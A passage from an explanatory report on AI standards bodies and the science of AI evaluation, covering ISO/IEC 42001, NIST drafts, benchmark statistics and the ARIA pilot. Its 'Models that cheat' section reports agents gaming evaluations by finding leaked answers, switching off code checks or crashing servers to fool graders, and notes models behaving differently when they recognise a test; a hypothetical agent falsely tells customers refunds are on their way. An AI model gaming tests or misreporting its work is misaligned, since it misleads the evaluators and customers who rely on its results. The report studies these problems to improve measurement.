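4. choose controls (measures that reduce or contain risk), compare them with a list of 38 in an annex, and justify leaving any out;
5. monitor the results, audit itself and have senior managers review the system regularly;
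6. correct failures and look for their causes.

The 38 controls include recording where data came from, keeping logs while the software is in use, and giving people a way to report harm. With these controls in place, if the software starts to underrate heart attacks, a log should show it and someone should have the job of responding.

But only one of the controls specifically covers verification and validation, and it requires the company to define its own measures and the criteria for using them. The standard does not specify a test or limit how many critically ill patients the software may miss, so two vendors could set very different limits and both conform, as two hospitals could under NIST's framework. It also has no accuracy benchmark and no test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

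ISO's sales page for ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), contrasts managing risk across an organisation with "looking at the details of specific AI applications". An auditor can certify that a company meets the standard, but the certificate covers how the company manages AI and does not show that a given product is safe.

### IEEE's route, without national votes

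At IEEE, the engineering institute that wrote IEEE 7000, the standards board approves a project, a working group writes the draft, and a larger group votes on it. Members take part as individuals in some projects and as organisations in others, rather than as countries. Each member has one vote, regardless of an individual's nationality or an organisation's size.

At least 75% of the voting group must return a ballot, and at least 75% of those who vote yes or no must approve. The working group must respond to comments, and if it changes the substance of the draft, the voters see the revised version.

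The main practical difference at IEEE is that participants do not have to agree on a national position first. An American engineer whose view would lose in INCITS/AI can still vote for it at IEEE. But employers often pay for their engineers' time on these projects, so an individual's vote may not be very independent. IEEE makes participants disclose their affiliations for this reason. IEEE 7000 took about five years, from 2016 to 2021, so the IEEE route is not obviously faster.

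### NIST's part, and its zero drafts

NIST's slide deck *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) describes government agencies as "one set of stakeholders among many" in the American system. NIST coordinates the agencies' views but has to argue for them in committees like everyone else. Its staff contribute to more than a dozen projects in SC 42, including ones on reliability, on red-teaming (testing by people who try to make a system misbehave) and on a common data format for incident reports, for which NIST supplies the editor. The slides also ask Americans to help form coalitions to "push back on ill-founded work", which suggests that much of the process is ordinary committee politics.

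Another part of NIST's job is research that committees can use later. With outside help, it has sorted possible subjects for standards by how ready they are:

- Terminology, security, privacy and methods of testing are urgent and ready for standards.
- Energy use, datasets for testing and the assessment of conformity need more scientific work first.
- Explainability, interpretability and the design of systems that help people make decisions need much more basic research.

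This is a problem for anyone who wants a standard for each of NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthiness, because one of the seven is "explainable and interpretable".

In March 2025 NIST began a pilot project to give standards committees a better start. It collects public comments, turns them into a full proposal for a standard, called a "zero draft", and submits this to a standards organisation. People who cannot spend three years on a committee can comment by email. NIST says it is doing this because AI standards are needed quickly and require input from a wider range of people than usually joins committees.

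NIST offered four subjects and chose two, documentation and testing. It put aside a map of AI terms and system designs, and measures against the risks of synthetic content such as deepfakes. At the end of July 2026, the project's position was as follows:

| Zero draft | Progress | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation of datasets and models | Outline in September 2025, full public draft in July 2026 | NIST revises the draft and submits it to INCITS/AI |
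| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Outline only, with comments due by September 2025 | NIST writes a full draft |

Neither had reached a standards committee by then, so it is too early to tell whether zero drafts save any time.

The documentation draft is the more advanced. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides templates for what a developer should publish about a dataset or model, and describes the trade-offs involved. For example, detailed test results help a buyer judge whether a model suits a task but may also help an attacker. The draft uses "shall" for some entries, but only to define what counts as conforming, and use of the draft is voluntary.

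INCITS/AI would have to propose the finished document to SC 42, and SC 42 would have to accept it. After that, NIST "will be just one voice among many", as Amironesei and Dunietz put it. If INCITS/AI submits the draft in 2027 and it takes as long as ISO/IEC 42001 did after its project plan, the standard will come out around 2030. A thorough first draft could shorten this, but the votes alone would still take most of a year.

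Groups commenting on the project want different things from it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), the country's biggest business lobby, praised NIST's outline and said that documentation for the public could benefit from more standardisation. The draft that followed deals entirely with such documentation, although others may also have asked for this. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, objected that the draft does not cover AI systems as a whole. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* summarises the CDT's argument that many of the most significant risks come from how a system's parts interact.

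The triage software illustrates CDT's point. A language model might summarise patients' notes accurately, while the program around it sometimes sends it the wrong patient's file. Even perfect documentation of the model would not reveal this. NIST says practices for documenting whole systems are less mature, so it has left them to future work. CDT pointed to several existing research frameworks and wanted NIST to commit to addressing the subject. Both could be right, since a committee might not be able to agree on any of those frameworks.

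The zero draft on testing will give organisations a general way to plan their testing and will not focus on specific methods, even though NIST ranks test methods among the subjects that are urgent and ready. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it will therefore leave a lot to whoever does the testing.

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

An AI agent is a system that can take actions by itself, such as writing and running code, answering email or buying things. Companies began using agents widely before there were agreed ways for an agent to prove whom it is acting for, or for a website to check what the agent is allowed to do. In response, NIST's testing center, then called CAISI, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026.

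NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* divides the work into three "pillars": industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. A protocol is a set of rules that lets different programs exchange information. According to the project's page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps, and writes voluntary guidelines for industry to build on, while the National Science Foundation funds work on open-source software. NIST also researches how agents can identify themselves and develops security tests.

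Protocols have their own pillar because much of the work on agents happens outside standards committees. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside tools and data. OpenAI and Google, two of its main competitors, announced support for it within about five months. No formal standards body moves that fast, but Anthropic did not have to hold a vote or hear an appeal.

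The Initiative began mainly with requests for advice. NIST set deadlines of March 9 for information on the security of agents and April 2 for comments on a paper about their identity and permissions. It also planned meetings, starting in April, on what was keeping particular industries from adopting AI. GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* reported that by May the center had a project on barriers to agents in healthcare, finance and education.

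By December 2026 the center had published evaluations of several Chinese models and more guidance on testing, but NIST did not list a standard for agents among its publications. That was to be expected after ten months. The Initiative leaves the standards to industry, so its success will depend on what committees and open-source projects do with the guidelines and research.

### Whether AI should rely on voluntary consensus

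The argument for this system is that committee members have the expertise, a fair process makes the result legitimate, and companies are more likely to adopt a standard they helped to write. If all three are true, the government should usually join these committees instead of writing its own standards.

The premise about expertise is partly sound, since the companies that make and buy AI usually know it best, but expertise goes out of date quickly. Companies were already deploying agents by May 2026, when Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards, said the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to evaluate predictive systems, the older kind that produces a forecast or a score.

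Dunietz also gave a partial answer to this. GovCIO Media quotes him saying that everyone is still deploying the older systems, so a late standard can still be useful. Some standards go out of date slowly. The risk assessments in ISO/IEC 42001 apply to a chatbot as well as to the systems of 2019. ANSI also lets committees keep an American National Standard permanently open for comments and revision.

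These replies work for vocabulary, record-keeping and management, but are much less convincing for tests of what the newest models can do. A test of whether a model can break into computer networks may need to change with every generation of models, and a process that takes three years cannot keep up. It seems better to leave such tests to guidelines and benchmarks, at least until the methods settle.

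The claim to legitimacy rests on the rules for openness, balance and appeal. The obvious objection is that industry fills most of the committee seats. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a committee page from about 2024, lists chipmakers, software companies, defence contractors and a tractor manufacturer, along with five federal agencies, two universities and one charity concerned with catastrophic risks, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. INCITS's *AI*, the page for the committee's officers, lists a chair from CertientAI and three other officers, from Google, Accenture and Microsoft.

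The rules on balance do not necessarily prevent this. A committee must consider separate categories for producers, users and the general interest, but it can decide it does not need the third. A bank that buys a chatbot is a user, so a committee of AI developers and their corporate customers could count as balanced with hardly anyone representing the public. *Understanding “Balance” Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations* (Contreras, 2019) found that criteria such as balance and openness have no generally accepted definition and that organisations apply them differently. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) traces these criteria to several sources, including antitrust law, trade law and public procurement rules. Those areas of law deal largely with fair treatment among businesses, which may be why the criteria do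 more for competitors than for the public.

Defenders can reply that chipmakers, cloud providers and hospitals want different things. A group needs two-thirds of the votes to prevail, federal agencies take part, and other countries can outvote the Americans in SC 42. These checks protect well against one company writing its own product into a standard, but poorly where companies agree with each other, as they might about avoiding expensive tests or numerical limits on harm.

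Civil-society groups could argue against this, but few of them attend. A project like ISO/IEC 42001 takes years of meetings, often abroad. A small charity may have nobody to spare, and fee waivers don't cover staff salaries. ISO also charges 225 Swiss francs for the 51 pages of ISO/IEC 42001, though SC 42 has supported making its standard on AI terminology free. Miranda Bogen of CDT said at the same event as Dunietz that it has long been hard to involve a wide range of professions, partly because the conversation gets stuck on technical processes.

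Zero drafts are a reasonable answer to the problem of access. CDT could criticise NIST's documentation draft without joining a committee, and NIST has to consider the criticism before the document goes to INCITS/AI. But the committees can later remove anything a charity persuaded NIST to include, and the charity may not be there to object. Publicly funding such groups to take part in the whole process would probably help more.

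Some evidence supports the third premise, adoption. India adopted ISO/IEC 42001 without changes, and iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) records the standard's publication in Slovenia in May 2026 as a European standard. An American agency's rule would not spread this way. But these decisions by standards bodies do not show how many companies follow the standard or whether their products became safer.

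Companies may also adopt ISO/IEC 42001 partly because it lets them set their own limits. A standard that failed half the products on the market would be harder to pass. One can defend the easier standard as a first step, since a company that already keeps logs and assesses risks will find it easier to meet a stricter rule later. While the standard is voluntary, the companies least interested in safety can ignore it. Congress or a regulator could make it compulsory, as Congress did with the toy standard, but they would still have to decide how much harm is acceptable, because the committee did not.

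## When a benchmark score counts as a measurement

Organisations that use ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's risk framework choose their own tests. For a language model, they usually choose an automated benchmark, in which a program marks the answers, often with the help of a second language model, and reports the percentage that are right. Such a benchmark is inexpensive to run and easy to repeat, but the percentage can be much less meaningful than it seems.

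Suppose the company behind the hospital's triage software rebuilds it around a language model and advertises that the model scores 90% on a benchmark of medical exam questions. The hospital wants to know how often the software will give a patient the wrong level of urgency, which the benchmark may not measure even if the 90% score is accurate.

### Validity, reliability and reproducibility

Nobody can observe "clinical judgment" directly, so evaluators treat it as a construct, an abstract quality that a test is meant to measure. Construct validity is the extent to which the test does measure it. Exam questions set out the relevant facts and offer a few possible answers, while a patient having a heart attack may only complain of indigestion. A model could do well on the exam because it knows a lot of medicine and still be bad at triage. It may also have seen the questions and answers in training,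 which is called contamination, and then the score partly measures memory.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from ten governments' AI testing bodies, distinguishes construct validity from external validity, which is whether test results carry over to real conditions. A benchmark made from old triage notes would measure roughly the right construct. But if experienced nurses wrote all the notes, the score might not hold for notes a trainee wrote in a hurry.

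A test is reliable if repeating it gives about the same result. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so one question can produce several different answers, and some variation remains even at the setting meant to remove the randomness. The overall score can still be reliable when the answers to individual questions are not. A model with a 90% chance of being right about each of 1,000 patients will score close to 90% on every run, but the patients it gets wrong will differ from run to run.

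In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report what they call preliminary findings from their study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with five attempts at each task. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but their overall measure of reliability improved only slightly. That measure includes consistency, how well a model handles reworded instructions, and whether it can predict when it is likely to fail.

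A score is reproducible if someone else who follows the same procedure gets the same result. The vendor's 90% would not be reproducible if the hospital ran the same exam and got 82%, perhaps because the vendor had tried 30 ways of wording the instructions and not mentioned which one it used. The research group Epoch AI compared developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, with results from its own runs. Google had reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch got 84.8%. For Mistral Large, Epoch's result was 2.7 points higher than the developer's. Chance could easily explain both gaps, which is mildly reassuring, but the comparison covers only one benchmark and one model per company.

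### NIST's draft guideline, from objective to report

On January 30, 2026, CAISI released NIST AI 800-2, a draft guideline on automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's main audience as technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently evaluate AI. NIST also hopes the draft will help people who read evaluation reports, such as procurement staff. It covers three stages of work.

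In the first stage, the evaluator states an objective and then picks a benchmark to fit it. The order matters because an evaluator who starts with a popular benchmark tends to make claims about whatever it measures. The objective should also specify whether average behaviour is enough. A hospital comparing two products might want the average, but a hospital worried about deaths would want to know about the worst mistakes.

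The ten-government guidance builds on NIST's draft and gives more detailed checks for choosing a benchmark. An evaluator should read some of the questions, compare their format with the intended use, and look for signs of contamination. The benchmark also needs to be at the right level of difficulty. A benchmark is "saturated" when the best models all score so well that it can no longer distinguish between them. The hospital would probably reject the medical exam at this stage and look for a benchmark built on triage cases.

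The second stage begins with a protocol, the full procedure for presenting tasks to the model and scoring its output. NIST gives four principles for protocol design: comparability between models, external validity, control of costs, and performance optimisation, which means adjusting instructions and settings until the model does as well as it can. These principles conflict with one another. For example, giving every model the same instructions looks fair, but instructions that suit one model may make another look worse than it is.

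Scoring rules can matter even more. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting a question right and the evaluator lets it try five times.

| Scoring rule | Expected score on this question |
|---|---|
| Average of the five attempts | 50% |
| Correct if most attempts are right | 50% |
| Correct if any attempt is right | 97% |
| Correct only if all five are right | 3% |

Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds makes sense for a security agency that wants to know whether a model can ever break into a network, since an attacker can keep trying. The same rule does not suit triage, where the nurse sees only one answer. A reader who sees only a score of 97% cannot tell which rule was used.

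The evaluator then writes the code, runs the test, tracks the results and looks for faults. Many faults are mundane. A model may give the right answer in a format that the marking program cannot read, or a cloud provider may serve a cheaper, weaker version of the model. The ten-government guidance recommends starting with small trial runs, keeping complete logs and reading transcripts of failures. If a language model marks the answers, people should check a sample of its marks.

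Errors in the answer key can be particularly misleading. Rabanser and colleagues found errors in a customer-service benchmark's key that caused a model to lose marks and appear overconfident when it was confident and correct. When they restricted the test to tasks with verified answers, nearly every model's predictability score improved.

The third stage covers analysis and reporting. NIST identifies two sources of uncertainty that add together. A model's answers vary randomly, and the benchmark could have contained other questions. Changes in the wording of instructions can add variation that the statistics leave out. NIST suggests publishing results for individual questions as well as totals, and treats the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice. Finally, the evaluator should qualify the claim. For example, a test can support the claim that "this model chose the right urgency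 level for 80% of 200 written cases, with these instructions", but not the broader claim that "this model can do triage".

### What commenters wanted from the final version

NIST took comments until March 31, 2026, and asked which practices were established, which were only emerging, and when other tests would work better. It did not plan to publish the replies, but some commenters published their own. *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from a group of civil-rights and civil-society organisations, supported the aim of making evaluations more valid and reproducible and called for NIST to expand the work.

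In the Princeton comment, Rabanser and colleagues asked NIST to treat reliability as an objective in its own right, since NIST's own risk framework makes "valid and reliable" the base for every other characteristic. The draft lets evaluators set the number of attempts per question by weighing cost against uncertainty. Rabanser and colleagues would require several attempts and have evaluators reword instructions, simulate technical faults and ask the model how confident it is. They also wanted reports to cover the severity of failures as well as their number, because returning a result in the wrong format and deleting a company's database both count as one wrong answer.

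There is a strong case for requiring repeated attempts and varied wordings in tests of agents, which can do damage on a single bad run. But for a small organisation comparing chatbots, attempting every task five times in several wordings could multiply the cost of a test many times over, so a firm requirement might lead it to test less.

It is not yet clear which of these suggestions NIST accepted. The ten governments were still citing the January draft of AI 800-2 in July, and the center's news list included no final version in early December 2026. The only settled part of NIST's advice so far is a companion report on statistics.

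### Which questions the error bar covers

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two meanings of "accuracy". Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in a benchmark. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions the benchmark could have included. The best estimate of both is often the same percentage, but the uncertainty can be very different.

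Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, about as many as GPQA Diamond, and a model answers each one ten times. It gets 160 questions right every time and the other 40 wrong every time, so 80% of its 2,000 answers are right. The table gives three possible standard errors for this score. A standard error shows roughly how far an estimate is likely to be from the true value.

| How the analyst treats the data | Standard error | 95% interval | What it answers |
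|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 independent answers | 0.9 points | 78.2% to 81.8% | How the model would do on similar questions, if these had been 2,000 different ones |
| 200 questions from a larger population | 2.8 points | 74.5% to 85.5% | How the model would do on similar questions |
| These exact 200 questions | 0 | 80% | How the model does on this benchmark |

The figure of 0.9 is wrong for this data, whether the analyst wants the accuracy on these exact questions or on similar ones. The nine extra runs repeated the first run's results, so the analyst has 200 pieces of information about similar questions, not 2,000. The error for these exact questions is zero because an eleventh run would give 80% again.

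To see where the figures come from, let *p* be the model's chance of getting a particular question right, *n* the number of questions and *k* the number of runs. Let *B* be the variance of *p* between questions, and *W* the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which measures how inconsistent the model is on a single question. Then

standard error for these exact questions = √(*W*/*nk*)

standard error for similar questions = √(*B*/*n* + *W*/*nk*)

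In the example, *p* is always 1 or 0, so *W* is zero and *B* is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The second formula gives √(0.16/200), or 2.8 points. If the model instead had an 80% chance on every question, *B* would be zero and *W* would be 0.16, and both formulas would give √(0.16/2,000), or 0.9 points. More runs reduce only the error that comes from inconsistency, so the evaluator needs more questions to reduce the rest.

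This affects comparisons between models. Suppose a rival gets 168 of the 200 questions right, also with the same result every time. It gets 24 questions right that the first model gets wrong, and 16 wrong that the first gets right. The rival is better on this benchmark by four points. But if the 200 questions are treated as a sample of similar questions, the standard error of that difference is about 3.1 points, so the first model could still be the better one across such questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, likewise warns that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A company choosing a model for its own work usually cares about generalised accuracy.

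### A statistical model of questions and answers

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a standard tool in other fields that AI evaluators seldom use. A simple version for right-or-wrong answers is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *u*

Here *a* is the AI model's ability and *u* is how easy the question is. The left side converts a probability into a number that can take any value, so adding ability and easiness never gives a probability above 100%. The statistical model is called "mixed" because *a* is fixed for each AI model, while *u* varies from question to question, usually following a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ.

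If *a* is 1.4, the AI model has about an 80% chance on a typical question, where *u* is zero. Its chance falls to 35% on a hard question with *u* at −2 and rises to 97% on an easy one with *u* at +2. Generalised accuracy is the average chance over the bell curve. With σ at 2 this is about 70%, lower than the chance on a typical question, because hard questions lower the chance more than easy ones raise it.

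The NIST team tried the method on simulated data and on results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a mixture of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). On GPQA Diamond, all the methods gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy but different uncertainties. The simplest method, which divides the standard deviation of the results by √*n*, gave the widest intervals. Running each question several times narrowed them, and the GLMM narrowed them further. For benchmark accuracy, the simplest method gave intervals that were much too wide, just as 2.8 would be too wide for a model that gives the same answers every time.

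A GLMM can also show how difficulty varies within a benchmark. In GPQA Diamond, chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. The question-writers' difficulty ratings had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the writers may have misjudged the difficulty even for people. Either would be a reason not to assume that a model with a good score on "expert" questions has an expert's abilities.

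The same method can distinguish between two tasks with equal average scores. A group of models scored about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid. A model was more likely to be consistently right or consistently wrong on a table problem, and more likely to change its answer between runs on a logic problem. A developer could look for what the failed table problems have in common, while asking each question several times and taking the majority answer might help more with the logic problems.

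The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as that question difficulties follow a bell curve. They won't if a benchmark contains a batch of broken questions that no model can answer, though analysts can partly check for this. Analysts can also choose what to treat as variable. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used a GLMM for yes-or-no questions that language models answered about 200 research papers. It treated the papers as a random sample and the questions as fixed, which suits a researcher who wants to ask the same questions about other papers. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) gave each prompt its own random effect because the researchers had run the same prompts repeatedly under different conditions.

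Better statistics make a score more precise but cannot make it valid. If the hospital's vendor tested its model on 20,000 medical exam questions, the standard error would be tiny, but the hospital would still know little about how well the model performs triage.

### Models that cheat

An agent benchmark gives a model a longer task and tools to complete it, such as a web browser or the ability to run code. The model can also use those tools to score points without doing the task. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's past evaluations for this behavior. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has implemented it, in a way that subverts the measurement.

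Models have cheated on benchmarks in two ways. In "solution contamination", a model finds information that gives away the answer, for example on the internet. In "grader gaming", it exploits a weakness in the automatic marking, for example by switching off the checks on its code.

| Benchmark | Task | Kind of cheating | Successful cheating, as a share of all logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Security puzzles | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
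| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Exploiting known security flaws | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

CAISI found these cases by having AI models review the transcripts and rate their confidence, from 1 to 10, that cheating occurred. According to NIST, the counts include cases with an average rating of at least 5. The counts are lower bounds because the reviewers can miss cases.

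Most of the shares are too small to change a ranking, but 4.8% could. In the example with 200 questions, that would be nearly ten questions, and the two models were only eight apart. On CVE-Bench, some models crashed the target server with a generic attack when they were supposed to exploit a particular flaw, and the marking program counted this as a success. A security agency reading the score would overestimate the models' skill at exploiting flaws.

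Cheating also makes comparisons unfair. A model that follows the intention behind the instructions gets a lower score than one that looks up the answers, even if the instructions did not forbid looking things up. NIST's *Background*, a companion page from late 2025, argues that for measurement the evaluator's intention matters, not the model's. A model that misunderstood the rules distorts the score as much as one that deliberately broke them.

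Other evaluators had found the same problem. Scale AI, a company that also tests models, found some models searching online for benchmark answers. When it blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that models could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

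Newer results suggest that models still cheat on tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* covers cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute concluded that how a model cheats depends strongly on its training, not just its capability. CAISI's percentages from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how often current models cheat.

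Hamin and Edelman recommend reading transcripts with help from AI tools, closing loopholes in the tasks, and telling models clearly what they may do. They also want evaluators to agree on rules for each benchmark, since scores obtained with internet access are not comparable to scores obtained without it. Some fixes make a test less realistic. For example, cutting off internet access makes cheating harder, but programmers normally have it when they work.

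Keeping the questions secret helps against contamination. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which began in July 2026, does this and is starting with models that handle both images and text. But secret questions do not stop a model from exploiting a weak scoring program, and outsiders who cannot check the questions for mistakes have to trust that NIST wrote good ones.

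### What universities and the NIST AI Consortium contribute

Universities were working to make benchmark scores comparable before the government had a testing center. In 2022, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford published *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM). Developers had mostly been choosing which benchmarks to report, and the average model had results for only about 18% of HELM's core tests. HELM raised this to 96% by running 30 models under the same conditions. Besides accuracy, it measured robustness, fairness, bias, toxic language, efficiency and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right).

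HELM showed that one academic group could test much of the industry in a uniform way. Its original tests are now mainly of historical interest because models have improved so much. Giving thirty models the same tests does not establish construct validity, which is whether the tests measure what they are meant to measure.

Carnegie Mellon works more directly with NIST, which awarded it $6 million in September 2024 for a joint center on the science of testing and measuring AI. The impossible benchmarks, which measure the weakness of other tests, are a good example of what university researchers can add to the field. A company has less reason to fund research that may lower its own scores.

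The research consortium that formed around CAISI, now the NIST AI Consortium, is broader. It concentrates on AI innovation and adoption, and NIST has given it six task groups on measurement and evaluation. It is probably useful to NIST because a hospital or bank can describe failures that a general benchmark would miss. NIST needs this information for its work on tailored tests, including the draft "TEVV-Athlon" method described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). But members volunteer, so small organisations may struggle to take part, as they do in standards committees.

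### What ten governments agreed on and left open

The international network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later dropped "safety" from its name, as the American center did. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. CAISI hosted a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the members published a first list of shared practices and open questions in February 2026. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) notes that the list reflects much of CAISI's work, including AI 800-2. The British AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the fuller guidance in July, after a meeting in Seoul.

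Much of this guidance matches NIST's draft. The members agree that evaluators should define the construct first, report uncertainty, document their settings and look for cheating. They also give firmer advice than most on one common mistake, which is to adjust the instructions on the same questions that produce the final score. An evaluator who does this may find instructions that happen to suit those questions and no others. The network suggests dividing a benchmark into three separate parts:

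- two to five questions for trying things out by hand;
- 70–80% of the questions for adjusting instructions and settings;
- 20–30% for the final score, which the evaluator does not look at until then.

This protects validity but makes the score less precise. With 200 questions, only 40 to 60 would be left for the final score. For the model that always gets the same 80% of questions right and the rest wrong, the standard error for similar questions would rise from 2.8 points to between 5.2 and 6.3. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions matters more, so an evaluator with a small benchmark might reasonably adjust less and keep more questions for the final score.

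The members have not agreed on what an evaluator with little money may leave out, or whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice. This is a large gap because the guidance is meant for independent evaluators, who are often short of money. The members also left several subjects for other documents, including how to build a benchmark, attempts to break a model's safeguards, most of the problems specific to agents, and uplift studies. The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results either, so two governments could follow it exactly, get the same score and disagree about whether the model is safe to release.

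Another open problem is that a model may behave differently when something in a task suggests it is being tested. Evaluators can search transcripts for places where the model mentions being tested, and the network recommends reporting any they find. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers are still working out how to measure that. A benchmark of realistic triage cases would be as vulnerable as any other if the model could tell that the cases were a test.

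## Testing whole systems and monitoring them in use

Most benchmarks test a model, but people use a system that includes the model, its instructions, documents, software tools and filters, and the staff who step in when it fails. A system can be bad even if its model is good, and one that does well in a laboratory can still do badly with real users.

Suppose a chain of appliance shops gives its customer-service chat to an AI agent, a language model that can look up orders, read the returns policy and issue refunds. The agent reaches the right outcome in 92% of a benchmark's 500 simulated conversations, so the chain puts it to work. A month later, staff check a sample of the chats that the agent marked as resolved. One customer in eight did not get what the chain owed them, mostly for these reasons:

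- Someone had loaded last year's returns policy, and the agent correctly applied a time limit that no longer existed.
- The refund software sometimes timed out, and the agent told customers that their money was on its way.
- Customers left out their order numbers or asked about two appliances at once. The benchmark's simulated customers were clear and patient.

Testing the model alone could not have found the old policy file or the faulty refund software. Testing the whole system in a laboratory might have found both, but it would have missed the confused customers unless the testers had thought to imitate them.

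### ARIA's three levels of testing

NIST announced a programme for this kind of problem in 2024, called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). It tests applications at three levels, which NIST (2025) defines in its report on the pilot:

- Model testing uses a fixed list of prompts to check what the application can do. Despite the name, the prompts go to the whole application.
- Red-teaming has people try to make the application break its rules.
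- Field testing has people use the application as they might in ordinary life.

In the example, model testing resembles the benchmark the agent passed. A red-teamer might pose as another customer to get an address, and a field tester might try to return a noisy dishwasher. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* quotes NIST's Mark Przybocki as saying that human testers can reveal effects nobody knew about in advance, including good ones.

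Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to NIST. Each of the pilot's three scenarios was a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk.

| Scenario | What the application should do | Risk it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without giving away the plot | Release of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Suggest food that fits the user's diet and preferences | Problems with personalisation, such as harmful bias |
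| Pathfinder | Help to plan a trip | False statements made with confidence |

Model testing used three prompts about the series *Friends*, eight about a July 4 barbecue and five about a trip to Baltimore. The barbecue prompts asked for hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian, for someone with nut allergies, and for someone who wanted them "the more raw, the better". Field testers chatted with the application for as long as they liked, then answered a questionnaire about whether they trusted it and would take the trip or cook the meal.

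An application could break a rule by releasing something forbidden or by withholding something allowed. This definition is sensible because the shops' agent would be useless if it protected everyone's privacy by refusing to discuss any order.

### What the pilot found

Seven annotators labelled 508 conversations. Four of them assessed risk, and when asked whether the chatbot had broken a rule, they answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. In a separate set of calibrated judgments, there were 49 yes answers and 218 no answers. Calibration usually means that annotators first agree on how to apply a question. These figures don't measure how often chatbots fail in ordinary use, because red-teamers were trying to cause failures and more than one annotator could judge the same conversation. But annotators were unable to decide in 15% of answers in the first set,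 which suggests that even people with a full transcript often struggle to tell whether a chatbot has broken a simple rule.

NIST combined the annotators' labels and the testers' answers into a Contextual Robustness Index from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk. NIST published example results for one application in each scenario.

| Level | Pathfinder application | TV Spoilers application | Meal Planner application |
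|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The overall score in each column is the worst of the three levels' scores, so a good result at one level cannot offset a bad one at another. NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each has a different application and task.

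The travel and television applications looked safest under fixed prompts and worse with people, as the shops' agent did. The meal planner looked worse under fixed prompts than with people, perhaps because its prompts were unusually awkward. Users and annotators also disagreed. In field testing of the travel application, the users' answers gave a risk score of 1.67 and the annotators' labels gave 3.06. The meal planner showed a similar gap, while users of the television application saw more risk than the annotators did. A company that relies on customer satisfaction could therefore miss many errors, because a customer who believes a false promise of a refund will be satisfied at first.

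These results are weak evidence about AI applications in general, because the scores come from three applications and a handful of prompts, and NIST was still working out how to include uncertainty in them. NIST also waited until after the testing to decide which questions counted towards validity, though it says future evaluations can settle this in advance. The pilot mainly showed that one laboratory could run all three kinds of test and combine the results. NIST has since written a planning manual for organisations that want to run a similar evaluation.

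### The four stages of a TEVV-Athlon

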